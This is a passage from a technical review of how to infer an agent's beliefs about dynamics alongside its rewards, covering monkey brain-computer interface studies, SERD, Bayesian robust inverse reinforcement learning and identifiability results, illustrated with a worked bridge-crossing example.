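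That gap matters for the dispute over forward models and policies. A monkey that had only learned which activity to produce for each direction could yield the same M̃, and Golub and colleagues accept that their results don't exclude an inverse model. They also found that versions of the method with different kinds of internal prediction, including none, did about equally well on held-out trials. The 65% is therefore evidence about M̃, not about how the monkeys kept track of the cursor.

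*The dynamics of motor learning through the formation of internal models* describes people learning to steer a cursor with body movements, and fits an inverse model to them. It assumes the inverse is linear, but notes that a linear mapping can have nonlinear inverses when several commands lead to the same result. If a monkey had learned a nonlinear inverse, M̃ could only approximate it.

### A false belief or a better decoder?

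Like any good decoder, M̃ is a matrix that turns neural activity into velocities pointing at the target. In the published decision letter for *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, the reviewers asked whether M̃ was simply the mapping that the experimenters should have used. Golub and colleagues replied that driving the cursor with M̃ might well improve control, and left this for future experiments. But an improvement wouldn't answer the question, because control should get better whether M̃ matches what the monkey believes or is merely less sensitive to noise.

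The reviewers also raised the second possibility, and a small example shows how it could happen. Suppose the true velocity is u₁, and the monkey knows this. When it wants a velocity of 4, both units have an average activity of 4, but each is typically off by 2, independently of the other. The average of the two units is typically off by only 1.4. Fitting the combination that best matches the goal will therefore give the average, and an observer will conclude that the monkey thinks both units move the cursor equally. The fitted model will appear to explain 29% of the error, although the monkey has no false belief. The real mapping already combined all the recorded units, which leaves less noise to remove, but a brief calibration is unlikely to have found the best combination.

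In one of several controls, Golub and colleagues set D̃ to zero so that the fit couldn't benefit from smoothing over time. The fit still explained 54% of the error in monkey A and 46% in monkey C, compared with a cursor that was also unsmoothed. Most of the method's success must therefore come from the pattern of activity across units at each moment.

In another control, they took the part of the activity that has no effect on the cursor and shuffled it between moments. The cursor's movements stayed the same, but internal models fitted to the shuffled data had errors at least about as large as the cursor's. This is good evidence against overfitting, because a method that only fitted noise should also have succeeded on the shuffled data. The result also means that the activity with no effect on the cursor contains information about the target. A false belief would have that result, but so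 would noise. In the noise example, shuffling the second unit would remove the benefit of averaging.

The method also failed when Golub and colleagues gave it the cursor's velocity instead of the neural activity. In the table above, it would have only the velocities 4, 2 and 0, and no fixed rule can turn all of them into an intended 4. Golub and colleagues expect the same limit to apply to hand velocities in a reaching task. It may still be possible to estimate believed dynamics from behaviour, because the cursor's velocity is an outcome, while the neural activity is the monkey's action, and observers of everyday behaviour can often record actions directly, as Reddy and colleagues do.

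The reviewers also suggested that the monkeys knew the mapping but couldn't produce the neural activity it required. For example, a monkey that could push the cursor only up, down, left or right would have to zigzag towards a diagonal target. Golub and colleagues checked the velocities the monkeys had produced and found them in every direction, with gaps typically less than a quarter of a degree. Some directions may still have been harder to produce than others.

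To test the noise explanation, Golub and colleagues simulated a monkey whose beliefs were correct. They grouped the recorded activity patterns by the direction each would move the cursor, averaged each group to get an ideal command, and added noise taken from the recordings. The simulated commands had larger errors through M̃ than through the true mapping, whereas the real activity had smaller ones. If M̃ were only a good noise filter, the simulated commands should also have had smaller errors through M̃.

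However, the simulation treats the direction the cursor went as the direction the monkey wanted. In the noise example, it would group activity of 6 and 4 under a wanted velocity of 6, although the monkey wanted 4. The first unit would then look perfectly accurate, and the average of the two, 5, would look worse. This sorting favours the true mapping, so the simulation is weaker evidence against the noise explanation than it seems. A harder test would simulate a monkey with correct beliefs aiming at known targets, fit a new internal model to that monkey's activity, and see how much false belief the method finds.

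### Speed control and a changed mapping

Designers of these interfaces have long had trouble giving users good control of the cursor's speed, and Golub and colleagues' fitted models suggest a reason. According to M̃, the monkeys intended the cursor to be stiller before the target appeared, and faster afterwards, than it actually was. At one moment mid-movement, for example, the active units' pushes lined up in the monkey's internal model but partly cancelled each other in the true mapping.

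They regard this as independent support for the method because the fit made no assumption about speed. It does give some support, but the steadier hold isn't strong evidence for a false belief, because a decoder that averaged out more noise would also make a resting cursor steadier.

The more convincing evidence comes from days when the experimenters deliberately made monkey A's belief false. After about 170 successful trials, they rotated the directions in which some or all units pushed the cursor and left the rest of the mapping unchanged. They rotated a quarter of the units by 90° on 5 days, half by 60° on 20 days, and all by 30° on 11 days. The overall effect was like the rotated cursor in a reaching experiment. The monkey then completed about 365 trials with the new mapping, and on 33 of the 36 days the experimenters restored the old mapping afterwards.

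Golub and colleagues refitted the internal model to a moving window of 48 trials. When the mapping changed, the cursor's errors jumped, but the activity still pointed at the targets when they interpreted it through the current M̃. Over the following trials M̃ shifted towards the new mapping, and it shifted back when the old one returned. The window is too long to show what happened in the first few trials after a change, but the overall shift is clear. The method was tracking something the monkey learned, since a fixed property of the neurons' noise could not easily explain these shifts.

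The experiment doesn't show how much of the 65% comes from false belief. Before the change, M̃ stayed different from the true mapping, and the monkey showed no sign of improving. Golub and colleagues suggest that errors were too rare to cause changes to an internal model that was already good enough. But a monkey with correct beliefs would also have had nothing to learn, and any apparent mismatch caused by noise should persist however long the monkey practises. The mismatch that remained after the monkey adapted to the new mapping is ambiguous for the same reason.

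### Which activity the monkey treats as irrelevant

*Constraints on neural redundancy* (Hennig, Golub and colleagues, 2018) uses the method to study which patterns of activity the brain produces when many would move the cursor identically. A monkey's false beliefs complicate this question. In the two-unit example, activity of 4 and 0 is equivalent to 1 and 1 in the monkey's view, but the two patterns move the real cursor at different speeds. Other patterns may be equivalent under the true mapping but not in the monkey's view, so researchers who used only the true mapping might mistake a deliberate change of command for variation that didn't matter to the monkey.

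Hennig and colleagues recorded from three monkeys as each used an easy cursor mapping and then a harder one. They reduced the activity of about 90 units to the 10 dimensions in which the units varied together most. Only two of these dimensions moved the cursor. They used internal model estimation to work out which dimensions each monkey treated as moving the cursor. This was especially important for the harder mapping, because the monkeys' aim usually remained worse than with the easy one. When errors were measured using the fitted internal models, they were more similar across the two mappings.

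They then compared six hypotheses about the activity in the other eight dimensions. The hypothesis with the lowest error in 41 of 42 sessions was that this activity is related in the same way to the activity that moves the cursor, whichever mapping the monkey is using. Its predicted distributions differed from the real ones by 13.4%, but the limited data made an error of about 7% unavoidable.

All of these results also held when Hennig and colleagues used the true mapping. Their conclusions would therefore stand even if internal model estimation were wrong, so they can't be used to test whether M̃ captures a monkey's real beliefs.

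The result complicates the 2015 study. If activity that doesn't move the cursor is tied to activity that does, it contains information about the intended movement even when the monkey's beliefs are correct, as with the second unit in the noise example. A fit could use this information to cancel noise, making M̃ differ from M without any false belief. Hennig and colleagues' data don't show how large this effect would be, but they make it harder to dismiss.

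### If the monkey isn't aiming straight at the target

Every estimate of M̃ depends on the assumption that the monkey aims straight at the target from where it thinks the cursor is. Golub and colleagues defend this as a reasonable first approximation, because the cursor moved straight on average and they saw no clear evidence that the monkeys had another goal, such as making the path as smooth as possible. As with the straight reaches in the force field, a wrong assumption about the goal would distort the estimate of belief.

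A monkey might know the true mapping perfectly but always aim 10° clockwise of the target because it prefers a curved approach. The fit requires intended velocities to point at the target, so it will rotate every unit's push 10° anticlockwise. The monkey's entire error will then appear in M̃ as a false belief, even though the monkey has only an unusual preference.

An effort cost can have a similar effect. Let g be the velocity that would take the cursor straight to the target, and suppose the monkey chooses its activity u to minimise

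|Mu − g|² + λ|u|²

The first term penalises missing the intended velocity, and the second penalises neural activity. If one unit of activity produces a velocity of s in some direction, the monkey will produce only s²/(s² + λ) of the velocity it needs in that direction. This holds exactly if M drives the two directions separately. Suppose s is 2 horizontally and 1 vertically, and λ is 1. The monkey then produces 80% of the horizontal velocity it needs and 50% of the vertical, so when the target is at 45°, the cursor sets off at 32°. To remove the 13° error, the fit has to make the vertical pushes 1.6 times as strong relative to the horizontal ones. An observer would infer that the monkey overestimates its vertical pushes, when it knows their strength and is saving effort.

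Neither example can explain Golub and colleagues' main result, because each distorts the cursor's velocity by a fixed rotation or stretch. Fitting their method to the cursor's velocity alone could have corrected such a distortion, but when they tried this, they saw no improvement. The real errors must depend on features of the neural activity that can't be recovered from the velocity. Hennig and colleagues' results are also evidence against a simple preference for less activity. When they assumed that monkeys choose the pattern with the fewest spikes, their predictions differed from the real distributions by 73%. Assuming that monkeys stay as close as possible to some other baseline reduced the difference to 31%, still more than twice the error of the best hypothesis.

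More complicated preferences could still mislead the method. A monkey might tolerate a slightly inaccurate command because changing its previous pattern of activity takes effort. Its errors would then depend on that pattern, and M̃ might correct for them using activity that doesn't move the cursor. Experimenters could check for this by changing the reward while keeping the mapping fixed, for instance by giving more water for faster movements. The monkey's belief about what each unit does should stay the same, so if M̃ changed, some of what the method had attributed to belief would be due to preference.

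People with paralysis also use implants to control cursors, and they could help test the assumption about aim more directly. The experimenter could ask them where they were trying to send the cursor and compare their answers with the directions inferred from M̃. Their reports might be imperfect, especially for corrections made within a fraction of a second, but they would be evidence about the goal that doesn't come from the neural activity used in the fit.

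## Estimating reward and believed dynamics from a single likelihood

Golub and colleagues knew which target the monkey was trying to reach. An observer of everyday behaviour usually knows neither what a person wants nor what they believe, and has to estimate both from the same record. Herman and colleagues proposed a general method for this, called simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics (SERD). The unknowns are the reward function R, the believed dynamics B and the true dynamics T. The observer knows the possible states and actions, the discount factor and a set of recorded paths.

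### Which data bear on which unknown

SERD looks for the R, B and T that make the recorded paths most probable. The log-likelihood of one path is

log P(s₀) + Σ [log π(a | s; R, B) + log T(s′ | s, a)]

The sum runs over the steps of the path. The probability of the starting state, P(s₀), doesn't depend on any of the unknowns, so the observer can ignore it. The choice term, log π, depends only on R and B, and the transition term, log T, depends only on T.

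If B and T have separate parameters, the observer can estimate T by counting transitions but has to infer R and B from the choices alone. If the observer instead assumes that B equals T, the choices and the transitions are both evidence about the same dynamics.

That assumption can be very useful. Suppose nobody in the record crosses the bridge, so the observer can't estimate the chance of falling by counting falls. The observer knows that the traveller's dislike of falling, L, is 20, and sees her take the detour on 99.3% of trips. She must therefore believe that the chance of falling is 0.30. An observer who assumes B equals T concludes that the true chance is also 0.30. This is a good inference if she knows the bridge well. If the true chance is 0.05, she is mistaken, and the observer's estimate is wrong too.

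### The gradient of the soft Q-function

Herman and colleagues fit the parameters by gradient ascent. They work out how a small change in each parameter θ would change the log-likelihood, and then move every parameter a little in the direction that raises it. For a choice, the calculation is

∂ log π(a | s)/∂θ = ∂Q(s, a)/∂θ − Σ π(a′ | s) ∂Q(s, a′)/∂θ

A change to the estimated reward or believed dynamics makes the recorded action more probable if it raises that action's value by more than it raises the values of the available actions on average. The average weights each action by how likely the person is to take it.

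The observer therefore needs the gradient of the soft Q-function. In SERD the reward depends on the state and the action but not on the next state, so the gradient has three terms:

∂Q(s, a)/∂θ = ∂R(s, a)/∂θ

  + γ Σ [∂B(s′ | s, a)/∂θ] V(s′)

  + γ Σ B(s′ | s, a) Σ π(a′ | s′) ∂Q(s′, a′)/∂θ

- The reward term, on the first line, is the change in the immediate reward. R is a weighted sum of features, such as the brightness of a map square, so the derivative for a feature's weight is just the value of that feature. For a parameter of B it is zero.
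- The belief term, on the second line, is the effect of moving believed probability from one next state to another. Moving it towards a more valuable state raises Q. For a reward weight it is zero.
- The future term, on the third line, brings back the effects on later choices, for reward weights and beliefs alike.

All three terms are zero for a parameter of T, because changing the real world without changing the person's beliefs does not change their plan.

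In the bridge example, suppose the observer currently guesses that q is 0.05 and L is 20, which gives the detour a probability of only 7.6%, and then sees the traveller take the detour. The derivative of the log-likelihood is 27.7 for q and 0.046 for L, so raising either would help to explain her choice. A gradient step of size 0.001 raises q from 0.05 to 0.078 and L by less than 0.0001. The observer has now explained the detour almost entirely by the traveller's beliefs. But if the observer had measured the risk in percentage points, a step of the same size would have moved q 10,000 times less. The division of the explanation between belief and reward therefore depends here on the observer's units, and nothing in the traveller's behaviour justifies one division over another.

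### The algorithm and its cost

The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Estimate the dynamics from the recorded transitions, and pick starting values for the reward weights.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation for Q, using the current R and B.
3. Convert Q into choice probabilities.
4. Solve for the gradient of Q.
5. Add up the gradients of the choice and transition terms over the whole record, move the parameters, and go back to step 2 until they settle.

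Step 4 is a set of linear equations, one for each combination of parameter, state and action. Herman and colleagues estimate that solving them directly takes on the order of N(|S||A|)³ operations, where N is the number of parameters and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Another method is to start from any guess and apply the gradient equation repeatedly, which takes on the order of N(|S||A|)² operations per pass. They prove that this method converges to a single answer, with the error shrinking by at least a factor of γ on each pass.

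At a γ of 0.99, cutting the error to a hundredth of its initial size can take about 460 passes. With 100 states and 5 actions, that is roughly as much computation as the direct solution, so repeated passes save computation mainly on larger problems. The proof guarantees a single gradient for any given parameters, but more than one set of parameters may be best.

### Two experiments with a well-informed walker

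Herman and colleagues tested SERD on a simulated walker crossing a grid made from a satellite image. The walker could stay put or try to move in one of four directions. On open ground, a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and slipped to each side with probability 0.1. In forest, it succeeded with probability 0.3, and otherwise the walker ended up in one of the other possible squares at random. The walker therefore had to weigh short cuts through the forest against longer but more reliable routes. The reward for a square was 6 times its brightness, which favoured roads, plus 6 at the goal.

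Herman and colleagues fitted two reward weights and 45 transition parameters. They compared this fit with a two-stage method that used the same choice model but estimated the dynamics from the recorded transitions and then held them fixed. They also compared it with relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which reweights sampled paths instead of solving for the walker's plan.

SERD gave a higher probability to new paths from the true walker, and it estimated the dynamics and the policy more accurately. Its advantage on new paths was statistically significant with more than three demonstrations. The second experiment applied the estimated rewards and dynamics to a different satellite image, without new demonstrations. SERD again predicted the true walker's paths best, and the difference was significant at least when it had learned from more than 12 demonstrations.

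SERD's formulation allows false beliefs, but both experiments set the believed dynamics equal to the true dynamics. The walker knew exactly how the terrain worked, and Herman and colleagues fitted the model on that assumption. They left comparing B with T to future work. The results are good evidence that an expert's choices can help an observer learn dynamics the expert already knows, but not that SERD can recover a mistaken belief.

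### When optimism looks like reward

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that if B is free to differ from T, an unregularised fit can mistake false optimism for a high reward, or the reverse. An action's value depends on both reward and believed dynamics. If someone keeps choosing an action, the observer can make that choice more probable by raising the reward for it or by deciding that the person expects it to lead somewhere good.

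A change in reward can exactly offset a change in beliefs. If we replace the beliefs B with any other beliefs B′ and subtract γ Σ (B′ − B) V from the reward for each action, every Q and every choice probability stays the same. In the bridge example, a traveller with q at 0.30 and L at 20 and a traveller with q at 0.05 and L at 170 both value the bridge at 1. Ten thousand trips past the same bridge wouldn't distinguish them, though other kinds of data might.

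Wei and colleagues conclude that methods like SERD can't in general recover the true reward without further restrictions. Their proof relies on a reward that can take any value for each state and action. Herman and colleagues' grid had only two reward weights, and squares of the same terrain shared their transition probabilities, so the observer could not have made most of these trades there.

### A prior on how accurate the person is

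To limit the confusion, Wei and colleagues add a prior, a statement of what the observer thinks before looking at the choices. Theirs describes how accurate the person's internal model is likely to be. The fit maximises the average, over the record, of

log π(a | s; R, B) + λ log B(s′ | s, a)

The added term penalises beliefs that make the recorded transitions unlikely. When λ is 0, the observer assumes nothing about whether the person is right and learns B only from the person's choices. When λ is large, the observer requires B to match the recorded transitions closely.

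Several methods correspond to particular values of λ. If λ is 1, the objective is the one Herman and colleagues used in their experiments, where B and T were the same. It is also what economists call the full likelihood, which Rawat and Rust describe under the assumption of rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Wei and colleagues treat a λ near zero as roughly equivalent to SERD. That fits SERD's general formulation but not Herman and colleagues' experiments.

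The prior breaks the tie between belief and reward, but it can favour the wrong pair. Suppose the traveller believes the risk is 0.30 and has an L of 20, and over a very long record 5% of her few crossings end in a fall. The pair 0.30 and 20 explains her choices exactly as well as 0.05 and 170. Any λ above zero then favours the second pair, because it also fits the falls. The observer is back to assuming that the traveller knows the true risk, and so concludes that she dreads falling.

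If the observer already knows that L is 20, λ does produce a compromise, though a weak one in this case. Suppose the traveller takes 993 detours in 1,000 trips and crosses safely seven times. The best estimate of her q is about 0.30 with λ at 0, and raising λ to 10 lowers it only to about 0.29. She avoids the bridge because of her belief, so she produces very few of the transitions that could move the estimate towards the true value.

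### A small grid

Wei and colleagues first tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid, using 100 recorded paths of 50 steps each from a simulated expert travelling from the bottom left to the top right. They fitted their model with three values of λ, along with a two-stage method that estimated the dynamics first and then held them fixed. To compare the estimated rewards, they converted them into shares that add up to 1 over the grid. Under the true reward, the goal square has a share of 1.

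| Method | Share on the goal | Share on the goal and the two squares beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two-stage | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Joint, λ = 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Joint, λ = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Joint, λ = 10 | 0.41 | 0.89 |

A joint fit with almost no prior did no better than the two-stage method, and was worse at picking out the goal itself. With a moderate prior, it placed nearly all the reward in the right corner, and a much stronger prior gave a similar reward.

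Wei and colleagues also checked the learned dynamics for errors by simulating 100 paths from each fitted model and looking for diagonal moves, which the grid forbids. The two-stage model and the joint model with the weakest prior both produced many. The two-stage model's forbidden moves went in all directions, while this joint model's tended to point towards the goal. Under this joint model, a belief in short cuts accounts for part of the expert's progress, which is the false optimism that Wei and colleagues warn about.

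This expert had no false beliefs either. A prior that favours accurate beliefs should help in that case, so the experiment can't show how well the method would recover a false belief.

### Robustness where the data run out

Wei and colleagues' main interest is in training robots that behave sensibly in situations the demonstrations don't cover. They show that when λ is large, maximising the likelihood of the choices (with later choices discounted) is nearly the same as maximising

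(expected reward along the recorded paths) − (expected value of the starting state under R and B)

The value of the starting state is the total reward a planner would expect if B were true. Fitting pushes this value down while keeping the reward of the recorded paths high. Where there are many recorded transitions, the prior constrains B tightly. Elsewhere, fitting can make B pessimistic, so a robot that plans with B has little reason to enter unfamiliar states. Two-stage methods often need a separate penalty to produce this caution.

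The experiments used three simulated walking and hopping robots, with three sets of transition data for each and 10 expert demonstrations. They compared the full method and a simpler version for large λ with rival methods. The two versions outperformed the rivals in six of the nine settings and came very close to the best in two more. They did clearly worse in the ninth, probably because the transition data covered little of what the expert did and the fit became too conservative. The full method beat the simpler one in seven settings, but its training was less stable, and its performance swung between near-optimal and middling.

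These scores measure how well the trained robot moved, not whether the estimated B matched anyone's beliefs. The demonstrators were computer policies, so there was no human belief to recover. The pessimism could also mislead an observer who wants to learn what a person believes. If the person stays out of the forest because nothing they want is there, the observer could wrongly conclude from the fit that they think it is impassable.

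### What a joint fit gains, and where it fails

A simpler alternative, used by many current methods, is to estimate the dynamics first and the reward second. But experts visit few states and rarely try bad actions, so their data provides limited evidence about the dynamics. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) therefore estimates the dynamics using only a separate batch of data, collected from someone behaving differently in the same environment.

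Even then, an error from the first stage carries over into the second. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a guarantee for one such method. The squared error of the estimated reward is at most the sum of two terms, one that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and one for the error in the transition model. More demonstrations don't remove the second term. Perfect knowledge of T also wouldn't be enough to estimate the reward correctly if the person's beliefs about T were false.

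A joint fit can use the person's choices to correct the dynamics, which is how SERD worked with few demonstrations. If B is separate from T, a joint fit can also represent a person's mistaken beliefs about the dynamics, which the two-stage method can't. But an observer can't have both benefits in full, because the joint fit needs less data only by assuming that the person's choices reveal how the world works. The more mistaken the person might be, the less an observer should rely on that assumption.

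The joint fit also depends more on a good model of the dynamics. Rawat and Rust report an argument by Adusumilli and Eckardt that the full likelihood makes the best use of the data when the transition probabilities have a known, simple form. As the transition model gets richer, the full likelihood performs worse, and a method that works directly from the recorded transitions can outperform it. Two-stage estimation at least keeps a bad model of choice from distorting the estimated dynamics. In a joint fit, if the person is short-sighted and the observer assumes they plan far ahead, the fit can wrongly adjust B to account for the difference.

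### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made inverse reinforcement learning faster and better understood, but mostly by assuming that people's beliefs about the dynamics are correct. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) analyses maximum-likelihood estimation of the reward with known dynamics. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) does not estimate transition probabilities. It learns from recorded transitions, so it uses what happened in place of what the person expected and does not estimate a separate B.

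Two of the newer estimators in Rawat and Rust's survey, SEES (2024) and NNES (2025), come closer to a joint fit. SEES maximises the full likelihood minus a penalty for violating the Bellman equation, which lets it handle problems too large to solve exactly. NNES uses a similar penalty with a neural network. But the SEES likelihood uses the same transition probabilities for the person's plan and for the recorded outcomes, so it can't represent someone who is wrong about those probabilities.

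Other recent work allows for false beliefs but solves a different problem. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues that estimates what professional tennis players believe about where to serve, assuming they want to win the game. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) is closer to a joint method, since it shows when choices can reveal both a person's utility and a possibly incorrect prior. However, that prior is a belief about the situation the person faces, so it is more like a belief state than a set of believed dynamics. An observer who doesn't know the prior can recover only some features of part of the utility.

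*General agents contain world models* (2025) recovers transition probabilities from an agent's policy when its goals are known. It does this to show that a capable agent must have learned the actual dynamics to within some error, not to find the model the agent itself uses. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats both the reward and the agent's world model as uncertain, but it identifies which actions remain possible given the rewards and models the observer can't rule out, rather than estimating either one. None of this work from 2025 and 2026 estimates a reward together with a separate set of believed transition probabilities, which Herman and colleagues set out to do in 2016.

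## Which data separate a mistaken belief from an unusual reward

An observer can't work out whether a traveller has a mistaken belief or an unusual dislike of falling by watching more trips past the same bridge. The observer needs to see a different kind of trip, and the bridge example is simple enough to work out which kind.

### Changing the prize and the detour

Let the town be worth G and the detour cost c. The detour is then worth G − c and the bridge G − q(G + L). Let b measure how consistently she picks the better option (the earlier examples set it to 1). Her log-odds of taking the detour, which are the logarithm of its probability divided by the bridge's, are

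b[q(G + L) − c]

Two travellers reach a bridge where the true risk is 0.05. The fearful traveller knows the risk and has an L of 110. The mistaken traveller thinks the risk is 0.30 and has an L of 10. With G at 10, q(G + L) is 6 for both, so they make the same choices however burdensome the detour is. With G at 20, it is 6.5 for the fearful traveller and 9 for the mistaken one, because the mistaken traveller expects to lose the bigger prize more often. The table shows how often each takes the detour when b is 1.

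| Traveller | G = 10, c = 4 | G = 10, c = 8 | G = 20, c = 4 | G = 20, c = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful (q = 0.05, L = 110) | 88% | 12% | 92% | 18% |
| Mistaken (q = 0.30, L = 10) | 88% | 12% | 99% | 73% |

The last column is the most useful. When the detour is small, both travellers nearly always take it, so the observer would need many trips to tell 92% from 99%. When it is larger, ten or twenty trips would usually be enough to tell the travellers apart.

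An observer who doesn't know b, q or L can find them in order:

1. Vary c and hold G fixed. The log-odds fall by b for each unit of c.
2. Vary G and hold c fixed. The log-odds rise by bq for each unit of G, and dividing by b gives q.
3. Work out L, which is (log-odds/b + c)/q − G.

For the mistaken traveller, raising c from 4 to 8 moves the log-odds from 2 to −2, so b is 1. Raising G from 10 to 20 moves them from 2 to 5, so q is 0.30. L is then 6/0.30 − 10 = 10. b, q and L are all identifiable, meaning that enough data of this kind would determine a single value for each. The observer can estimate b here, instead of fixing it at 1, because the known values of G and c set the scale of the rewards.

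The third step is sensitive to errors in q when q is small. If the observer estimates the fearful traveller's q as 0.04 instead of 0.05, the estimate of her L is 140 instead of 110. For the mistaken traveller, the same error in q would change the estimate of L by less than 1.

### What the observer has to assume

The calculation needs known payoffs, stable beliefs and a correct choice rule, and each can fail without any obvious sign.

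Suppose the prize doubles from 10 coins to 20, but the mistaken traveller values the extra ten coins only half as much as the first ten. Her log-odds rise by 1.5 instead of 3, and the observer concludes that her q is 0.15 and her L is 30. A third prize could expose the error, because the log-odds should rise in a straight line with G if every coin is worth the same to her.

Her beliefs also have to stay the same when the prize changes. If the fearful traveller becomes more pessimistic when more is at stake, and her q rises from 0.05 to 0.07, her log-odds at the larger prize are 5.1, which makes her almost indistinguishable from the mistaken traveller. Beliefs can also change with experience, so the observer should offer the prizes in random order.

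The choice rule matters because the method recovers the q that a traveller acts on, which may differ from the one she would state. The traveller who leaves the handrail out of her plan acts on 0.30 although she knows the risk is 0.05. Someone who ignores the prize and weighs only the danger against the climb would not respond to G. From this, the observer would conclude that she thinks the bridge is perfectly safe, and then no finite L could explain her detours.

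Three prizes and three detour costs give nine proportions, and the formula has only three unknowns, so the observer can check how well it fits. A bad fit means that at least one premise is false, but the observer can't tell which. A good fit is weaker evidence, since the pessimistic traveller's choices could also fit the formula.

### Other ways to get the missing information

Varying the prize works because it adds new observations without adding new unknowns. Several other designs aim at the same thing.

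| Design | What it can pin down | What the observer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Several tasks with known rewards | Believed dynamics | People want what each task rewards and hold the same beliefs in all of them |
| Environments with different dynamics | Reward, up to a constant | The observer knows what people believe in each environment |
| Asking people what they expect | Believed dynamics | People act on the beliefs they report |
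| Teaching people a chosen belief | Reward, and the original belief if the observer also has choices from before the lesson | People adopt the belief fully and want the same things afterwards |
| A prior that keeps beliefs near the truth | Nothing by itself, but it chooses among pairs that fit equally well | People's errors are of the kind the prior allows |

Reddy and colleagues use tasks with known rewards. They say that their algorithm could in principle learn from tasks with unknown rewards, but that this usually makes the right dynamics too difficult to find. Even with a known reward, one task isn't enough, because the algorithm may fit a model in which the person expects every action to lead straight to the goal. They therefore recommend using several tasks.

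A small change to the bridge example shows why one task is not enough to identify a person's beliefs. Suppose the traveller might also meet a warden who turns her back. Compared with a safe crossing, she loses 20 if she falls and 5 if she is turned back, and her choices show that she expects to lose 3 on average. She might believe there is a 15% chance of a fall and no warden, or a 5% chance of a fall and a 40% chance of being turned back. In a second task where she loses 10 if she is turned back, her expected loss is still 3 under the first belief but is 5 under the second.

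The number of tasks needed grows quickly. In a world with 18 states and 5 actions, the choices in one task supply 72 independent proportions, while a full set of believed transition probabilities has 1,530 free numbers. Even with perfect data, an observer would need at least 22 tasks, unless they assume that the beliefs have a simpler form.

### Watching people in different environments

If the reward is unknown, the observer can watch people who want the same thing in places that work differently. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain what this adds. They begin with one environment whose dynamics the observer knows. With the noise level at 1, they show that any function v, which assigns a number to each state, could be the person's value function. For each v, exactly one reward produces the observed choices:

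R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

A world with 18 states therefore leaves 18 numbers undetermined. If v is zero in every state, the reward equals the logarithm of the choice probability. That reward describes someone who takes each action because they like it, without considering where it leads, and it fits the person's choices as well as the true explanation does.

A second environment gives a second formula for the same reward, with its own T and v. Setting the formulas equal produces linear equations for the two value functions. If the environments differ enough in their dynamics or discount factors, these equations fix the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect choices. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition: identification fails if the same altered reward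 can leave the choices unchanged in both environments.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Rolland, Viano and colleagues turned Cao and colleagues' condition into a test that a computer can run. The observer arranges the transition probabilities and discount factors in one matrix and computes its rank, which is the number of independent columns. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. They generated 100 random examples with 18 states and 5 actions, and all of them had the required rank of 35. A pair of 100-square grids also passed, although they differed only in how often a move went astray.

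The test always fails when the state includes something that changes by itself, such as the weather or a share price. A person might love windy days, but if nothing they do affects the wind, an observer can't learn this from their choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts solves the problem, but the observer may not need a full solution. On a windy grid, rewards learned from four experts, each facing a different pattern of wind, were enough to predict good behaviour under a pattern that none of them had faced. Limiting the possible rewards can also help. In a model of a firm's investment with 400 states, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799, but the reward became identifiable once the researchers assumed that it was a weighted sum of three known features.

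### When the actor misperceives the environments

These results assume that the person plans with T. Cao and colleagues also assume that the observer knows T, or has estimated it by counting what followed each action. If the person plans with false beliefs B, then B should replace T throughout the argument. The algebra doesn't change, so an observer who knows B in each environment can still identify the reward. But the rank test must then use B, because the person may believe that two environments work the same way when they don't.

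An observer who uses T instead can find a reward that fits the traveller's choices but is wrong. Suppose builders repair some bridges, lowering the true risk from 0.10 to 0.05, and the traveller doesn't notice, so she treats repaired and unrepaired bridges alike. If the two true environments pass the rank test, the only reward that fits both sets of choices, up to a constant, is the logarithm of her choice probabilities. The observer concludes that she likes detours and doesn't care where her actions lead. Fixing the detour's reward at −4 would have revealed the error, because no value of L could then explain why she avoids both kinds of bridge equally.

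A traveller who notices the repair can mislead the observer in another way. Suppose the mistaken traveller always thinks bridges are six times as dangerous as they are, so she believes the risk is 0.30 when it is 0.05 and 0.60 when it is 0.10. With G at 10 and L at 10, q(G + L) is 6 at the repaired bridge and 12 at the other. An observer who uses the true risks gets the same wrong estimate of L, 110, at both bridges. The observer would have to vary the prize, not the true risk, to reveal an error of constant proportion.

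Most errors are easier to detect. With 18 states and 5 actions, there are 90 equations, and a rank of 35 leaves 55 independent checks on whether any single reward fits both environments. Cao and colleagues' theorem allows for there being no such reward. If the checks fail, the observer learns that something in the model is wrong, but false beliefs are only one possible cause.

Rolland and colleagues allow for errors in the transition probabilities only in the observer's estimates. They show how small these errors must be to guarantee that if the estimated environments pass a test, the true ones would too. One could apply the same bound to the difference between T and B. It would then guarantee that someone who knew B could identify the reward, but not that a reward calculated from T is close to the right one.

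It is also hard to recover the missing beliefs by observing people in more environments. Each new environment of the same size adds 72 choice proportions to the data, but also up to 1,530 believed probabilities to estimate. The observer therefore has to assume that people's beliefs in different environments are related, for example that they misjudge every bridge by the same factor. A new task in the same environment doesn't require this assumption, because the person's beliefs about that environment stay the same.

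### What economists assume, and what they ask

Econometricians have usually supplied the beliefs by assuming rational expectations, which Rawat and Rust call "a strong identifying assumption". They also point out that even if the analyst knows the beliefs and the discount factor, the reward stays ambiguous unless it has a restricted form or the analyst knows the payoff of one action in every state.

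Economists call that action an anchor. In the bridge example, the anchor was the detour. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serial fiction in which the anchor was to stop reading, with an assumed payoff of zero. If the anchor is wrong, the model can still fit every choice perfectly while its rewards are false. The mistake becomes apparent only when the analyst predicts what people would do in new conditions.

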